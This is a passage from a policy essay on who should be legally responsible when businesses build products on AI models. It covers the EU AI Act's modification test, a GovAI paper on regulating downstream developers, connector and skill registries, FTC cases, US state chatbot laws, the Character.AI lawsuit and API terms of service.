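Computation is a reasonable measure of how much ability a developer has added to a model, but a poor measure of how much safety it has removed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites studies in which cheap fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. In one, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened the safeguards. The one-third test would miss these cases. The Commission accepts that few developers meet it today and may change its approach. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

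It can also be unclear who modified a model. When a developer fine-tunes a model through an API, the weights (the model's internal parameters) stay with the model company. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may help determine whether the developer or the company counts as the modifier.

### Regulating upstream first

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI ask what lawmakers should do about downstream developers who make a model more dangerous. They define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's foundation model. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and suited to many tasks.

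Their definition excludes businesses that use a model as it is, but their examples of modifications include prompting, tool use and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work). The travel agency's assistant might therefore count, because it has standing instructions and booking records. A firm that only passes customers' questions to an unmodified model would not.

They compare three options, which lawmakers could combine.

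One option is to regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them register or test their modified models. A regulator could then stop dangerous modifications directly, and honest developers would know what the law expected of them. But the number of regulated firms could be enormous. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Start-ups would find compliance harder than large companies, and some developers might ignore the rules because a regulator could never check them all. A developer may also lack the information to judge the risk, since it didn't train the original model.

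The second is to regulate the model makers. The law could require them to test how modifications might increase risk, restrict some modifications, and vet and monitor their customers. The third is to pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, and placing requirements on model makers whenever lawmakers regulate them. Model makers generally have more money and expertise than the developers who build on their models, and are far fewer in number. Many already monitor their APIs, limit fine-tuning and leave a safety margin in their tests for later improvements. A legal duty would bring the less careful model makers up to that standard without regulating thousands of small firms.

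They acknowledge serious drawbacks. The regulator would depend on model makers to stop a dangerous developer. Model makers can't foresee every modification, and many of the measures are impractical once a model's weights are public. A cautious company might forbid useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove it was complying.

They also found "surprisingly" few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm, though it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. They would therefore add direct duties only if harm persisted, and only for a few developers. The law would have to regulate the original model already, and the developer would have to have knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or have other reasons to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Unlike the one-third test, this rule would cover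 someone who removes safety training using very little computation.

### Does the argument fit connectors and skills?

Williams and colleagues wrote about people who modify models. A tool supplier usually gives the model a tool to call without modifying the model itself, so each of Williams and colleagues' reasons needs to be checked separately to see whether it applies to tool suppliers.

Some of the reasons for putting legal duties on model makers also apply to companies that run connector directories. OpenAI and Anthropic are larger than most of the developers in their directories, control what they list, and can block a connector's calls. It would therefore make sense to require them by law to check connectors before listing them, and again when the connectors gain new powers.

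A developer who fine-tunes a model may not understand what is inside it, but a connector's developer can see what happens to users' data on its own server, and the platform operator can't. The law therefore has good reason to put duties about stored data directly on the connector's developer, and European data-protection law already puts many there. These duties are also easier for a small developer to meet, because being truthful about where data goes requires no expertise in AI safety.

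Responsibility is harder to assign for skills. An anonymous publisher may post a skill to a public registry, and a user may then load it into an open-source agent running on a different company's model. The model company may never have heard of the registry. A legal duty on publishers won't deter a criminal whom nobody can identify, so it is more practical to regulate the registry, which can at least scan files and remove those that researchers report. But heavy duties could force small volunteer registries to close and push their users towards sites that no regulator can reach.

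The AI Act partly covers tool suppliers, because its duty to agree terms in writing includes suppliers of tools and services. But that duty applies only to high-risk systems and exempts tools publicly available under a free, open-source licence, so most of the malicious skills described earlier would probably fall outside it. The duty also fits poorly when an employee switches on a connector from a menu, since her company may have no written agreement with the connector's developer beyond standard terms.

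### Consumer-protection law in the United States

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it used this power in its case against Facebook. It can hold both model companies and product builders responsible, each for its own conduct. If the travel agency's software firm promises customers privacy and then sells their records, the FTC can pursue it without an AI-specific law. A model company that falsely claims to vet its developers could also be charged with deception.

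The FTC can sometimes take action against a company for giving others the means to deceive. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of letting subscribers generate detailed fake reviews. It did not charge the company that supplied Rytr's underlying model. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, so this kind of claim is an uncertain basis for holding a model supplier responsible.

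In its 2024 report, the Center for American Progress urged the FTC to study what model companies require of their API customers. In September 2025, the FTC opened a narrower inquiry into chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Snap, to answer questions.

### State chatbot laws

Several states have passed more specific laws. These four apply to different kinds of chatbot.

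| State and starting date | Who has duties | Main duties | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots | Disclose that it is an AI; limits on advertising and on selling users' data | State |
| Maine, September 2025 | Businesses whose chatbot could pass for a person | Tell consumers that they are not dealing with a human | State |
| New York, November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users that it is not human | State |
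| California, January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Similar duties, with extra protection for children | People injured by a violation |

Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026. California's companion chatbot law lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 for each violation. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the travel agency's assistant, but Maine's law could.

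The chatbot laws in California and New York place duties on the operator, meaning whoever provides the chatbot to users. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT. When another firm builds a companion chatbot on OpenAI's API, that firm is the operator, and the laws do not clearly require OpenAI to check that it complies. California's separate law on frontier models does bind large model makers, but it mainly requires them to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, so it would not help a parent whose child had a harmful conversation with an AI toy.

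### Suing the company behind the product

Injured people can still sue under tort law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology and helped build the product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed against both.

One claim against Google was that it was liable as the maker of a component. A company that supplies a sound part isn't usually liable for a badly designed machine, but it can be if it was substantially involved in fitting the part into the machine. The judge found the allegations sufficient for the claim to continue, which requires much less than proof. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

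The case offers limited help to someone injured by an ordinary API product, because Google allegedly had close ties to Character.AI, while OpenAI has no such ties to most of its millions of developers. A claimant would more likely have to show that the model itself was defective, or that its maker failed to take reasonable care after learning of the danger. Williams and colleagues note that this is hard when the companies hold most of the evidence. Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

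EU countries are also changing their rules, under a 2024 directive that treats software as a product and applies to products released after 9 December 2026. Claimants will be able to sue the maker of a finished product and, in some cases, the maker of a defective component, and the directive makes it easier for them to get evidence. It covers injuries and some damage to property and data, but a victim who lost only money to a romance scam couldn't claim under it.

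### What terms of service can do

A developer who signs up for an API accepts a contract. The contract can forbid uses that are legal, such as a political candidate's chatbot, and let the platform operator end the developer's access without going to court. It can also make the developer responsible for its own users and require it to pay the operator's costs if someone sues, a promise called an indemnity.

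The contract binds only the two companies that made it. If a toy harms a child, her parents usually can't sue the toy maker for breaking its contract with the model company, because they weren't a party to it. For the same reason, a clause disclaiming the model company's liability to the toy maker doesn't by itself cancel the family's claim. The EU's product-liability directive explicitly bars contracts from excluding liability to the injured person.

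An indemnity also protects the model company only up to the amount the developer can pay. If a court ordered the model company to pay the family $2 million, and the toy maker had promised to cover this but had only $200,000, the model company would bear the other $1.8 million. The model company therefore has a reason to ask about a developer's finances or insurance, but only if courts are willing to hold model companies liable.

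Terms can still matter outside the contract. A rule against toys for young children is evidence that the model company foresaw the risk, and a lawyer could ask what it did to enforce the rule. Under the AI Act, a provider that forbids high-risk uses can be released from its duty to help a developer who ignores the ban. Schnurr asks whether the provider should also have to back up the ban with technical safeguards. Without that requirement, a company could add the ban to its standard terms, continue to collect fees from developers of recruiting tools and leave them to comply alone.

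### Should model companies answer for their customers?

The Center for American Progress argued that Congress should not accept a system in which only the model company or only the product builder can be held liable. It wrote that much of the growth and profit in generative AI was likely to come from API customers. A model company that earns money from each request has the means to check who sent it, and liability would give it a reason to do so. Victims could also seek compensation from the model company if the product builder has no money or is on another continent.

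The main objection is that a company with many API customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor every use, as Schnurr notes. If it must pay for harm it could not detect, it may accept only large, insured customers, or read far more of its customers' traffic. Williams and colleagues warn that upstream duties could in this way strengthen already powerful companies. Developers could also become less careful if the model company had to pay for all the harm.

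These objections are stronger against strict liability, under which a company pays damages even if it did nothing wrong, than against a duty of reasonable care. OpenAI can't inspect every toy, but it can ask a new developer whether the product is for children, and it can investigate when a consumer group publishes a transcript. If it failed to take such steps, a court could find it careless without expecting it to know about every conversation.

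Nobody knows exactly what a duty of care requires until courts have decided some cases, and small developers can't afford to fight those first cases. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by listing a few basic checks. A model company that had carried them out would have a good defence against claims about risks it couldn't have known of, but not against a claim that it ignored a specific warning. The company that chose to put the model in a teddy bear would still be responsible for its own design in either case.
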